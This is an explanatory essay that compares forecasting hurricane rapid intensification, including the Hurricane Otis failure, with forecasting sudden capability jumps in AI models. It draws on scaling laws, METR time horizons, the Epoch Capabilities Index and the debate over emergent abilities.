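# Forecasting sudden jumps in AI capability: what hurricane rapid intensification teaches

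## Hurricane forecasts and AI progress: the terms needed

Hurricane forecasting is the prediction of where a tropical cyclone will travel and how strong its winds will become. Forecasts of a storm's path improved steadily for decades, but forecasts of its strength improved much more slowly, mainly because some storms strengthen very fast, which meteorologists call rapid intensification. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) face a split that looks similar. A model's average error falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power for training, while particular abilities, such as arithmetic or writing code, have sometimes appeared abruptly. Hurricane forecasters have long worked on predicting rapid intensification and have recorded how accurate their forecasts were, so their methods are worth studying for anyone trying to forecast jumps in AI capability.

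### Storms and how forecasters score themselves

*What is a hurricane?*, a page by NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, defines a tropical cyclone as a rotating low-pressure weather system with organized thunderstorms and no fronts (boundaries between air masses of different densities). It forms over tropical or subtropical water and draws its energy from the warm sea. It is called a tropical depression when its winds are below 39 miles per hour, a tropical storm from 39 to 73, and a hurricane from 74. Meteorologists usually measure wind in knots. One knot is about 1.15 miles per hour, so the hurricane threshold is 64 knots.

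A storm's track is the path of its centre. Its intensity is its highest sustained surface wind speed, averaged over one minute. Intensity describes only the place where the wind is strongest, so it leaves out much about the storm, including the size of its wind field. *Mariner's Tropical Cyclone Guide* (Flynn, 2023) warns sailors that a weaker storm with a wider wind field can be more dangerous to a ship than a stronger, compact one.

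The National Hurricane Center, the US agency responsible for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, issues an official forecast of both quantities every six hours. Each forecast covers eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, and the number of hours ahead is called the lead time. The forecasters consult many computer models but make the official forecast themselves, and the agency scores it separately from the models.

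Scoring a forecast requires a record of what the storm did. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page describes how staff build this record, called the best track, after the storm. They use all the available data to estimate the position of the storm's centre and its wind speed at six-hour intervals. Track error is the distance over the earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position. Intensity error is the size of the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, so 10 knots too high counts the same as 10 knots too low. The averages include a forecast only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both at the forecast's start time and at the time being forecast, so they leave out forecasts for times after the storm had dissipated.

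The best track is a subjectively smoothed record, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the agency's review of the 2025 season. Analysts deliberately remove wobbles too short for a six-hourly series to show. Even when the eye of a strong hurricane is clearly visible at noon, the best track may put the centre 5 or 10 miles away, because the noon position was unrepresentative. For this reason, even a "forecast" for the present moment has some error.

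A raw error says little about how good a forecaster is, since some storms are easy and others are not. Hurricane forecasters deal with this by running a deliberately simple forecast alongside the real one. For track the baseline is a model called CLIPER5, which knows how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving, and has no information about the current state of the atmosphere. The intensity baseline, Decay-SHIFOR5, works in the same way and also weakens the storm when its projected path crosses land. Skill is the percentage by which the forecast beats the baseline:

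skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025, official forecasts of Atlantic hurricane intensity 24 hours ahead were off by 9.2 knots on average, and the baseline was off by 13.3. Dividing the 4.1-knot difference by the baseline's error gives a skill of about 31%. For track at the same lead time, the errors were 32.6 nautical miles for the official forecast and 89.2 for the baseline, a skill of about 63%. A perfect forecast would have a skill of 100%, one no better than the baseline would have zero, and a worse one would have a negative skill.

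Forecast errors can grow even as skill improves, as happened in 2025. Official Atlantic intensity forecasts for five days ahead missed by 20.4 knots on average, 50% more than the 13.6 knots of the previous five years. Yet skill rose from about 32% to 46%, because the baseline's error rose even more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots. It was a hard year to forecast, with an unusually large share of rapidly strengthening storms. The error in knots matters most to people preparing for a storm, while skill is the better measure of whether the science is improving, although part of a high score can come from the baseline's failures.

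Some critics have argued that baselines this simple are poor measures of how hard a season was to forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues respond by citing an unpublished agency study of 1990 to 2009. It found that the intensity baseline's errors explained between 50% and 69% of the year-to-year variation in official intensity errors. The track baseline's errors explained 67% of the variation in official track errors a day ahead, but only 23% at five days. They conclude that the baselines are suitable, though imperfect, over a season or longer, and probably less useful for a single storm. This limitation matters for AI because forecasters often want to judge a single new model.

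Rapid intensification is a rise in a storm's intensity of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Meteorologists took this threshold from the upper end of past intensity changes. Flynn writes that a storm typically gains 10 to 20 knots a day under favourable conditions, and that about 5% of observed intensity changes reach the threshold. But every Atlantic storm on record that reached category 4 or 5, the top two categories on the five-step hurricane scale, went through rapid intensification on the way.

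An average error can almost completely hide such events. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts, missing by 5 knots in nine and by 45 knots in the tenth because the storm suddenly strengthened. The mean error is 9 knots, about the same as that of the official day-ahead forecasts in 2025, even though the forecaster was far off when accuracy mattered most.

### Measures of AI progress

Most of the AI systems discussed here began as language models, programs that learn to predict text. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is its average prediction error, so lower is better. Loss is usually calculated as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability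 of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. If the probability were one half, the loss would be about 0.69.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to compute, data quantity or model size. In its simplest form, loss = *a* × compute^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by the same factor. If *b* is 0.05, for example, that factor is about 0.89, so each tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11%. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), such laws are highly precise for aggregate loss but do not describe how one capability affects another. They also cover a shrinking part of the whole process, because improvements come increasingly from work done after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers,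 as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds.

People use a model for the tasks it can do rather than for its loss, so researchers measure its abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability. Weak models all score near zero, and strong ones all score near the top. When models reach the top, researchers call the benchmark saturated and have to write a harder one. This makes it difficult to compare models across many years, because the test that separated the models of 2020 cannot separate those of 2026.

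A capability index gets around the problem by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

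expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A statistical procedure estimates all of them together from the known scores. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The scale has no maximum and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

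A benchmark's slope affects how sudden a gain in capability looks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a shallow slope and ARC-AGI with a steep one. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain would therefore look like a leap to someone watching only ARC-AGI, but like decent progress to someone watching only WeirdML.

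The other common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had AI models attempt them, and fitted a curve for each model relating its chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Between those dates, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

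The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person, not, as the name may suggest, how long the model works unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Since May 2026 METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is weakest for the strongest models, where forecasters most need it.

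Given a trend like the 207-day doubling, we can roughly define a capability jump as a gain over a set period that is far larger than the earlier trend implies. Kwa and colleagues already had a candidate in o3, which lay above their long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They read it as a possible sign that the whole trend had sped up since 2024. One model above the line is not enough to tell whether it was a one-off or the start of a steeper trend, and the two possibilities lead to different forecasts for the next model.

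### Track or intensity?

Forecasting AI could be more like forecasting a storm's track or more like forecasting its intensity. If it is like track forecasting, extending the trend gives a fair first guess, better methods steadily shrink the error, and most surprises are modest. If it is like intensity forecasting, extending the trend may work well in most months and fail badly in a few. Those few may matter most, because some new abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, need safeguards ready before they arrive.

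Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared forecasting AI progress to forecasting the weather in a 2023 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He called the loss "super predictable", sometimes to several significant figures, but thought specific abilities were very hard to predict. He gave arithmetic and coding as examples, from his time working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and added that the change is sometimes very abrupt. Statistical averages of the weather can be predicted, he said, "but the weather on one particular day is very hard to predict."

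Amodei's comparison only loosely supports a parallel with hurricanes. He was talking about weather in general, and he contrasted an average over many days with the outcome of a single day. Averages are steadier than single outcomes in almost any field, because many of the individual variations cancel out. But a hurricane's track and intensity on a given day are both single outcomes, and forecasters still beat the baseline by twice as much on track as on intensity. Averaging can't explain that gap, so the explanation must lie in the physics of storms. Loss is an average over an enormous number of guessed tokens, so it is more like a month's mean temperature than a storm's track.

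The resemblance could be shallow. If loss is smooth only because it is an average, AI forecasters can learn little from hurricanes beyond what a statistics textbook would teach them. But if particular abilities depend on conditions that forecasters could identify and measure in advance, as meteorologists have tried to do for rapid intensification, similar methods might work for AI. No published work appears to compare AI progress with hurricane intensity, so the analogy still needs to be tested against evidence from AI before anyone relies on it.

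## Why a storm's strength is harder to forecast than its path

Cangialosi and colleagues report that over the past couple of decades, official track errors for Atlantic storms have fallen by about 75% at one to three days ahead and by 60% to 70% at four and five days ahead. Intensity errors decreased only modestly and varied widely from year to year. In 2024, they were above average at lead times from 12 to 96 hours, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2024*. In 2025, intensity errors were unusually large, yet track errors were below the average of the previous five years at every lead time.

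Researchers have described the record of intensity forecasts differently. Emanuel and Zhang (2017), in *The Role of Inner-Core Moisture in Tropical Cyclone Predictability*, wrote of "little improvement in forecast skill over the past few decades" and cited a 2014 paper by DeMaria and colleagues. Trabing and Bell (2020), in *Understanding Error Distributions of Hurricane Intensity Forecasts during Rapid Intensity Changes*, cited the same paper as finding statistically significant improvement at every lead time in the computer models that forecasters consult. Both can be right, because a small improvement is statistically significant if the sample is large enough. Cangialosi and colleagues later judged that official intensity forecasts had generally been more skilful in the previous 10 to 15 years than in the 1990s and 2000s.

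Errors in forecasting a storm's track are only weakly related to errors in forecasting its intensity, even though the track determines what water and winds the storm will meet. Trabing and Bell cite an agency review that found a correlation of only 0.2 between the two kinds of error in the Atlantic from 2010 to 2019, which means that track errors account for about 4% of the variation in intensity errors.

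### How much of the error comes from rapid changes

Trabing and Bell studied official intensity forecasts from 1989 to 2018 in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. They counted rapid weakening (a fall of at least 30 knots in 24 hours) as well as rapid intensification. In the Atlantic, 847 of 7,565 day-ahead forecasts, about 11%, covered a rapid change in either direction. The mean error in those cases was 21.6 knots, compared with 9.6 knots for all forecasts.

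When a storm intensified rapidly, the official forecast was almost always too low, most often by about 20 knots one day ahead and 40 knots two days ahead. In three decades, forecasters predicted only 16 of 481 Atlantic cases of rapid intensification (3.3%) one day ahead. They predicted rapid intensification only 30 times in that period, and were right slightly more than half the time.

Rapid changes therefore supply most of the very large errors but explain much less of the average error. When Trabing and Bell removed every rapid change from the Atlantic record, the mean day-ahead error fell from 9.6 to 8.1 knots, a reduction of 16%. The number of rapid changes in a year explained roughly 20% of the year-to-year variance in Atlantic error, and about 30% in the eastern Pacific, where such changes are more common. These figures only partly support the common view that rapid intensification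 is to blame for the slow progress of intensity forecasts. Trabing and Bell point out that rapid changes would account for a larger share of the error if each error were squared before averaging, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

Cangialosi and colleagues report that official forecasts' tendency to underestimate storms' strength has been shrinking for 10 to 15 years. But in *AIFS-TC* (2026), a test of a machine-learning forecast model, official forecasts for cases of rapid intensification were still off by 20.1 knots on average, and every system in the comparison, including human forecasters, underestimated the storms' strength.

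### What moves a storm and what strengthens it

A tropical cyclone moves mostly with the winds around it. Those winds blow around areas of high and low pressure that are often more than a thousand kilometres across, and global weather models represent features of that size well. A forecaster who gets the surrounding pressure pattern right will usually get the track roughly right too, even if they know little about conditions near the storm's eye.

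A storm's strength depends on a much smaller region than its path does. Wind blowing over warm water picks up heat and moisture. The moist air rises in thunderstorms around the centre, where its vapour condenses and releases heat. The warming lowers the pressure at the surface, so more air flows inward and the wind increases, which draws more heat and moisture from the sea. The storm keeps strengthening unless one of several things interrupts this loop.

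A storm's strong winds can weaken it by stirring the upper ocean and bringing up cooler water, which cuts off some of the storm's heat. A deep layer of warm water prevents much of this cooling. A layer of fresh water near the surface does too, because it resists mixing, as the oceanographer Karthik Balaguru explained in Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023). A satellite that measures only surface temperature can miss both layers.

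Strong wind shear, a large difference in wind between the lower and upper parts of the storm, tilts the circulation and keeps the thunderstorms from organizing around the centre. Dry air also hinders the storm, because rain falling through it evaporates and chills it. The chilled air sinks to the layer just above the sea, where its coolness and dryness cancel the heat and moisture that the ocean supplies. Emanuel showed in 1989 that the storm's inner core, the region of rising air around the eye, has to be almost saturated with moisture before this supply can strengthen the storm. But forecasters have few measurements of moisture there.

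Emanuel and Zhang condensed these influences into a pair of equations, meant as a very simple imitation of a fuller forecast model:

rate of change of *V* = *k* × (*a* × *P*² × *m*³ − *V*²)

rate of change of *m* = *k* × [(1 − *m*) × *V* − 2.2 × *S* × *m*]

Here *V* is the storm's maximum wind and *P* is its potential intensity, the strongest wind the warmth of the sea and the state of the atmosphere could support. The variable *m* is the moisture of the inner core, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S* is the wind shear. The factor *a* is 1 if the storm does not cool the sea beneath it and smaller if it does. The constant *k* depends on friction at the sea surface and the depth of the lowest layer of air.

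The first equation cubes the moisture term, *m*, so small differences in moisture have large effects. For example, a storm with winds of 60 knots and a potential intensity of 150 knots, over water that does not cool, strengthens fast if *m* is 0.9. It strengthens only about a tenth as fast if *m* is 0.6, and it weakens if *m* is 0.5. The storm has the same wind in all three cases, and a forecaster without measurements from inside it could easily fail to tell them apart.

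The second equation adds a feedback in which stronger wind moistens the core and a moister core strengthens the wind. Shear dries the core, which weakens the wind. A small difference in starting wind or moisture can therefore grow into a larger difference in strength between two storms, even when the sea and the surrounding air are the same for both.

### How small errors grow

Errors in a real forecast come partly from this kind of sensitivity and partly from faults in the model. Zhang and Emanuel (2016), in *On the Predictability and Error Sources of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasts*, separated the two with a perfect-model experiment. They treated one run of a computer model as the real storm and a second run of the same model, started with a slightly different wind speed or given different surroundings, as the forecast. Because both runs use the same equations, any gap between them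 must come from the changed input. Zhang and Emanuel then compared the growth of this gap with the errors of real-time forecasts from the same model, which also include errors caused by the model's faults.

For roughly the first few days, errors in the storm's starting intensity mattered most. Later, errors in forecasting its track and the large-scale winds around it became more important. This order makes physical sense because dry air several hundred kilometres away needs time to reach the core, whereas a wrong value inside the core affects the forecast almost at once.

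A wrong starting intensity caused especially large forecast errors for storms about to intensify rapidly. In such a storm, the feedback between wind and moisture is about to take effect, and the starting values help determine when it does. A small error in timing then becomes a large error in wind speed. If a storm gains 40 knots in a day and the forecast has the intensification beginning 12 hours late, the forecast will be about 20 knots too low partway through, even if it gets the final strength right. Zhang and Emanuel also found that starting the model too weak caused systematically larger errors than starting it too strong by the same amount.

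Their experiments held the core's moisture fixed, but in the 2017 paper they varied it, using Hurricane Joaquin, which strengthened very rapidly near the Bahamas in 2015. Neither the official forecast nor most of the models predicted this. Forecasts issued on 29 September for 3 October, when the storm's winds peaked at 135 knots, ranged from 60 to 140 knots. The forecast failure may have contributed to the loss of the cargo ship El Faro with everyone aboard.

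Emanuel and Zhang ran a detailed weather model many times from the same moment. They varied the wind and moisture within 300 kilometres of Joaquin's centre, kept conditions beyond 600 kilometres identical, and blended the inner and outer conditions in between. The runs differed in intensity about as much as the real forecasts had, but their tracks hardly diverged. In these runs, the large-scale surroundings mostly determined the storm's path, and the core mostly determined its strength. This is unusually direct evidence for this explanation of why intensity is harder to forecast than track, although it comes from one storm and one starting time.

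Varying only the moisture still produced a considerable spread in intensity. Runs of a simpler model also produced a considerable spread when they all started with exactly the right wind and differed only in the core's moisture. Even a perfect measurement of a storm's wind would therefore leave a good deal of uncertainty. Emanuel and Zhang knew of no published study of the error in the usual estimates of core moisture.

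A study of Hurricane Gonzalo (2014) followed the same process in more detail. Michael Fischer and colleagues at NOAA's Atlantic Oceanographic and Meteorological Laboratory (AOML) analysed an ensemble of 60 runs of one model. Each run began with small changes to the storm and its surroundings, about as large as the uncertainty in the observations. After 36 hours, the strongest and weakest runs differed in wind speed by 25 metres per second, or about 49 knots. NOAA AOML summarizes the work in *Study showing how to improve forecasts of rapid intensification*.

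In one group of runs, Gonzalo intensified rapidly from the start. In another, it strengthened gradually, weakened for a while, and then intensified rapidly. All the runs had similar areas of dry and moist air nearby, but the storms in the early group began slightly stronger, and their circulation was more nearly vertical. As dry air approached, their thunderstorms persisted and kept it out of the core. In the later group, the circulation tilted with height, dry air moved directly over the low-level centre, and the thunderstorms weakened. Those storms intensified rapidly only after moving into more favourable surroundings. An initial difference too small for forecasters to detect determined whether rapid intensification began at once or more than a day later.

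Jason Sippel of AOML and Michael Fischer reviewed the research on intensity forecasts and concluded that storms in moderate shear and moderate humidity are the hardest to predict, according to NOAA AOML's *Determining uncertainty*. A storm will probably strengthen in low shear and moist air, and probably won't in strong shear and dry air. Between these extremes, small details of the storm or its surroundings can determine whether it strengthens.

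Official forecast errors only partly fit this. Trabing and Bell found the largest errors where shear was low to moderate, the sea warm and the humidity moderate. In the eastern Pacific, the mean day-ahead error was 12.6 knots when shear, sea temperature and humidity all favoured strengthening, and 7.8 knots when all three were unfavourable. So the official forecasts were also poor in some conditions where strengthening was likely, perhaps because forecasters still had to judge how much and how soon. In both pieces of work, storms in hostile conditions were easy to forecast. A favourable environment allows rapid intensification but does not guarantee it, and a forecaster who knows the environment can often judge how uncertain the forecast is but not what the storm will do.

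### Hurricane Otis

Hurricane Otis struck Acapulco, on Mexico's Pacific coast, early on 25 October 2023. The National Hurricane Center publishes a short discussion with each forecast, and those for Otis show what the forecasters knew and expected as the storm approached. The table gives times in UTC, six hours ahead of Acapulco, and the agency's real-time estimates of wind speed.

| Forecast issued | Hours before landfall | Estimated wind at the time (knots) | Forecast peak wind (knots) |
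|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October, 09:00 | 21 | 55 | 75 |
| 24 October, 15:00 | 15 | 60 | 80 |
| 24 October, 21:00 | 9 | 110 | 120 |
| 25 October, 00:00 | 6 | 125 | 140 |

Otis came ashore at about 06:25 with winds of 145 knots, which Brown (2023) estimated from satellite data in *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 13*. The previous morning's forecast was about 70 knots too low, an error nearly seven times the day-ahead average for the eastern Pacific. By the evening of 24 October, the storm's winds had increased by 95 knots in 24 hours. Blake (2023), in *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 12*, reports that only Hurricane Patricia, in 2015, had strengthened more in 24 hours in modern times. Otis killed at least 50 people and left another 30 missing, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *What Factors Caused the Rapid Intensification Forecast Failure of the Hurricane Otis*.

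The forecasters knew that conditions favoured strengthening. On the morning of 24 October, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 8* (2023) noted sea temperatures of 29 to 30°C and wind shear that appeared to be falling. It gave a statistical estimate of about a 1 in 4 chance of rapid strengthening, so it put the official forecast at the high end of the model predictions. Six hours later, the center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 9* (2023) placed the forecast above most of the models and warned that further increases were possible. The forecasters' errors were smaller than their models' errors but still large.

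Forecasters had little information about the storm's core. According to the first of those discussions, they had no recent microwave imagery, satellite pictures that can reveal structure beneath the cloud tops, so they had to estimate the wind largely from the pattern of the clouds. An aircraft reached the eye at about 19:00 and passed through again an hour later. It found winds near 110 knots over a very small area, well above the satellite estimates, and the central pressure dropped by about 10 millibars between the two passes, as the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) reports. Four hours before the first pass, the estimate had been 60 knots. Either the wind rose by 50 knots in those hours or the storm was already stronger than anyone realized. Forecasters couldn't tell which, because no earlier flight had measured the wind directly.

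Because of that flight, forecasters changed their prediction from a minimal hurricane to a category 4. But by then landfall was nine hours away, and the new forecast was still 25 knots too low. In a special discussion that evening, they raised the expected peak to category 5.

The track forecasts for Otis also had problems. About 39 hours before landfall, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 5* (2023) reported significant disagreement among the models about where the storm would go. *Why did numerical weather forecasting systems fail* (Guillermo-Montiel, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2024) reports that two Mexican forecasts kept Otis out at sea even in runs started on 24 October. By that morning, the models the National Hurricane Center consulted mostly agreed on the path, but their wind forecasts still did not match what followed.

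Guillermo-Montiel and colleagues tried to find out why the forecasts had failed by running a weather model again after the event. When they started it from the global data that the Mexican forecasters had used, it failed as the original forecasts had. Those data had enough warmth and moisture, but their wind field contained strong shear that kept the storm from developing. When they started the model from a later reconstruction of the atmosphere, built from more observations than were available at the time, a hurricane developed. But the most important part of the failure remained unexplained, because none of their experiments reproduced the storm's actual intensity or its rapid intensification, including runs with a finer grid and runs that allowed the ocean to respond to the storm.

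Otis also showed that reducing a forecast to one number can hide a serious risk. Emanuel and Lin (2024) point out in *Hurricane Otis* that 30 hours before landfall, no operational computer model predicted that Otis would become even a marginal hurricane. Yet a statistical model that the agency ran routinely gave a 25% chance of rapid intensification, and some experimental ensembles showed a real possibility of hurricane-force winds near Acapulco. The rapid intensification that followed was consistent with the statistical forecast, but the 25% was the chance of a gain of about 30 knots and gave no indication that Otis would gain 95.

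### Missing knowledge and real unpredictability

A failure like this one can have two kinds of cause. Forecasters may lack knowledge they could gain with effort, because nobody measured the storm's core or because the model's physics is wrong. Or the outcome may depend on differences too small for any practical instrument to measure, so even an excellent model could give only a range of possibilities. Anyone forecasting AI has to ask which kind of cause is behind a surprising new ability, since better measurement would help with the first but do little for the second.

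There is good evidence that missing knowledge matters a great deal in hurricane forecasting. Zhang and Emanuel found that better models and observations could realistically make forecasts appreciably more skillful. Trabing and Bell cite a study of Hurricane Patricia in which adding measurements of the core winds to the model's starting data cut forecast errors by 40%.

Evidence also suggests a limit that better instruments would not remove. In Emanuel and Zhang's simulations of storms in moderate shear, differences in moisture near the sea surface that were too small to observe limited the accuracy of intensity forecasts, especially while the storms were developing. If the surroundings stayed constant, the simulated storms eventually reached similar strengths after intensifying rapidly, so the timing was much harder to predict than the final strength. *Learning a Stochastic Differential Equation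 Model of Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (2026) similarly states that rapid intensification occurs only in favourable large-scale conditions, but that in detailed models its timing depends on disturbances about as small as the models' own numerical errors. For a storm a day from the coast, timing may matter most. If Otis had begun to intensify rapidly 12 hours later, it would probably have been much weaker when it reached Acapulco.

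Intensity errors also stop growing after a while. Trabing and Bell found that errors in official intensity forecasts had about the same spread five days ahead as two days ahead. *On the Growth of Intensity Forecast Errors* reports a similar leveling off in one of the agency's main hurricane models over the 2012 to 2016 seasons and presents it as evidence that intensity is predictable only for a limited time. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because a storm's wind speed can vary only within certain bounds, so the errors of any forecast must level off eventually. With a better model and better starting data, they might take longer to do so.

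Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the failure to forecast Otis's intensification. The reruns used better large-scale starting data, but they could not fill in the missing measurements of the storm's core. Emanuel and Lin want more observations and a faster move to forecasts stated as probabilities. Forecasters can start giving probabilities before they have more observations, because they can estimate the chance of sudden intensification without knowing whether the uncertainty comes from the storm itself or from a lack of data.

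## Why an AI model's average error is easier to forecast than its abilities

A storm's intensity is hard to forecast for physical reasons, while the difficulty of forecasting an AI model's abilities has more to do with arithmetic. A model's loss is an average, and any single ability makes up a tiny part of it, so a forecaster can know a future model's loss almost exactly and still not know what the model will be able to do.

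### What the scaling law averages over

The simple scaling law given earlier needs one more term to describe real models. Nobody could always guess the next word of a text, however much they had read, so loss can't fall to zero. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) therefore adds a constant:

loss = *a* × compute^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *c* is the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove. To forecast a large model's loss, researchers train a series of small models, estimate the three constants from their losses, and put the large model's planned compute into the formula. Loss minus *c* falls along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers can make the forecast by extending the line.

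OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using small models that had at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results, the company predicted with high accuracy the model's final loss on a collection of internal computer code that was not in the training data. If *b* were 0.05, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute would cut the reducible part of the loss by about 37%, so a forecast over that range tests whether the method can predict a substantial drop.

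Part of this regularity comes from averaging over many tokens. If a test covers *n* tokens and the errors on them are independent, chance variation in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it is 100 times smaller for a million tokens than for a hundred.

Averaging can also smooth out changes that have nothing to do with chance. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that training adds the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the *i*-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^*α*, where *α* is greater than 1, and that lacking any skill costs the same each time it comes up. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives a short derivation of what follows. Once the model has learned the *n* most common skills,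 its remaining loss is the sum over all the skills it still lacks:

remaining loss ∝ 1/(*n*+1)^*α* + 1/(*n*+2)^*α* + … ≈ constant × *n*^(−(*α*−1))

The loss follows a smooth power law, even though the model learns each skill all at once. If *α* is 2, a model with 100 skills has a remaining loss of about 1/100, in arbitrary units. Learning the next skill takes the model from useless to competent at that skill, but lowers the loss by only about 1/10,000, or 1% of what remains.

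Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also used an automatic method to sort a language model's behaviour into skills, and found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the exponent their theory required. They call this result tentative. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were hidden in the average.

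Averaging explains much of the smoothness of loss, but not why loss follows the same power law across more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. Michaud and colleagues' theory explains this only by assuming that the frequencies of skills also follow a power law.

### Early forecasts of abilities

The contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities was already familiar before GPT-4. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall loss changes slowly. Amodei co-wrote the paper, which contained the comparison with daily weather and seasonal averages that he made in his interview a year later.

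Their clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. In another example, Google models that wrote computer programs barely improved as their size increased about a hundredfold. Their success rate then rose from 6% to 13% when their size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

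OpenAI did forecast one ability of GPT-4 successfully. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it found that the average of −ln(pass rate) followed a power law in compute. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

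This method works only if every small model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. Otherwise the model's measured pass rate is zero, and there is no trend to extend. The method therefore suits abilities that small models already have to a slight degree, and it excludes the problems on which a new ability would look most like a jump. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) builds on the method by measuring the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Forecasters can adjust the number of attempts, which affects how predictable the result is.

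OpenAI also reported that its earlier models did worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew larger, but that GPT-4 reversed this trend. Extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute increases, performance stays close to random guessing and then rises sharply. One of the paper's many examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data can lower such thresholds.

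Experts can misread the reason a model fails a test. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and recommended trying a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and about eight times the training compute, later succeeded.

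Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these sudden gains came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only if all *L* of its tokens are correct. The chance of a correct answer is then about *p*^*L*, which can rise sharply while *p* rises steadily. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but its curves still resembled the published ones.

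Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The abilities appeared suddenly when only exact answers counted, but improved gradually when the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. On a larger set of questions, smaller models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

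Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in their original paper and found that loss on six emergent tasks improved even among small models whose scores were no better than guessing. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues' account covers many of those tasks too, because a model that must rank the correct option first gets no credit for coming close.

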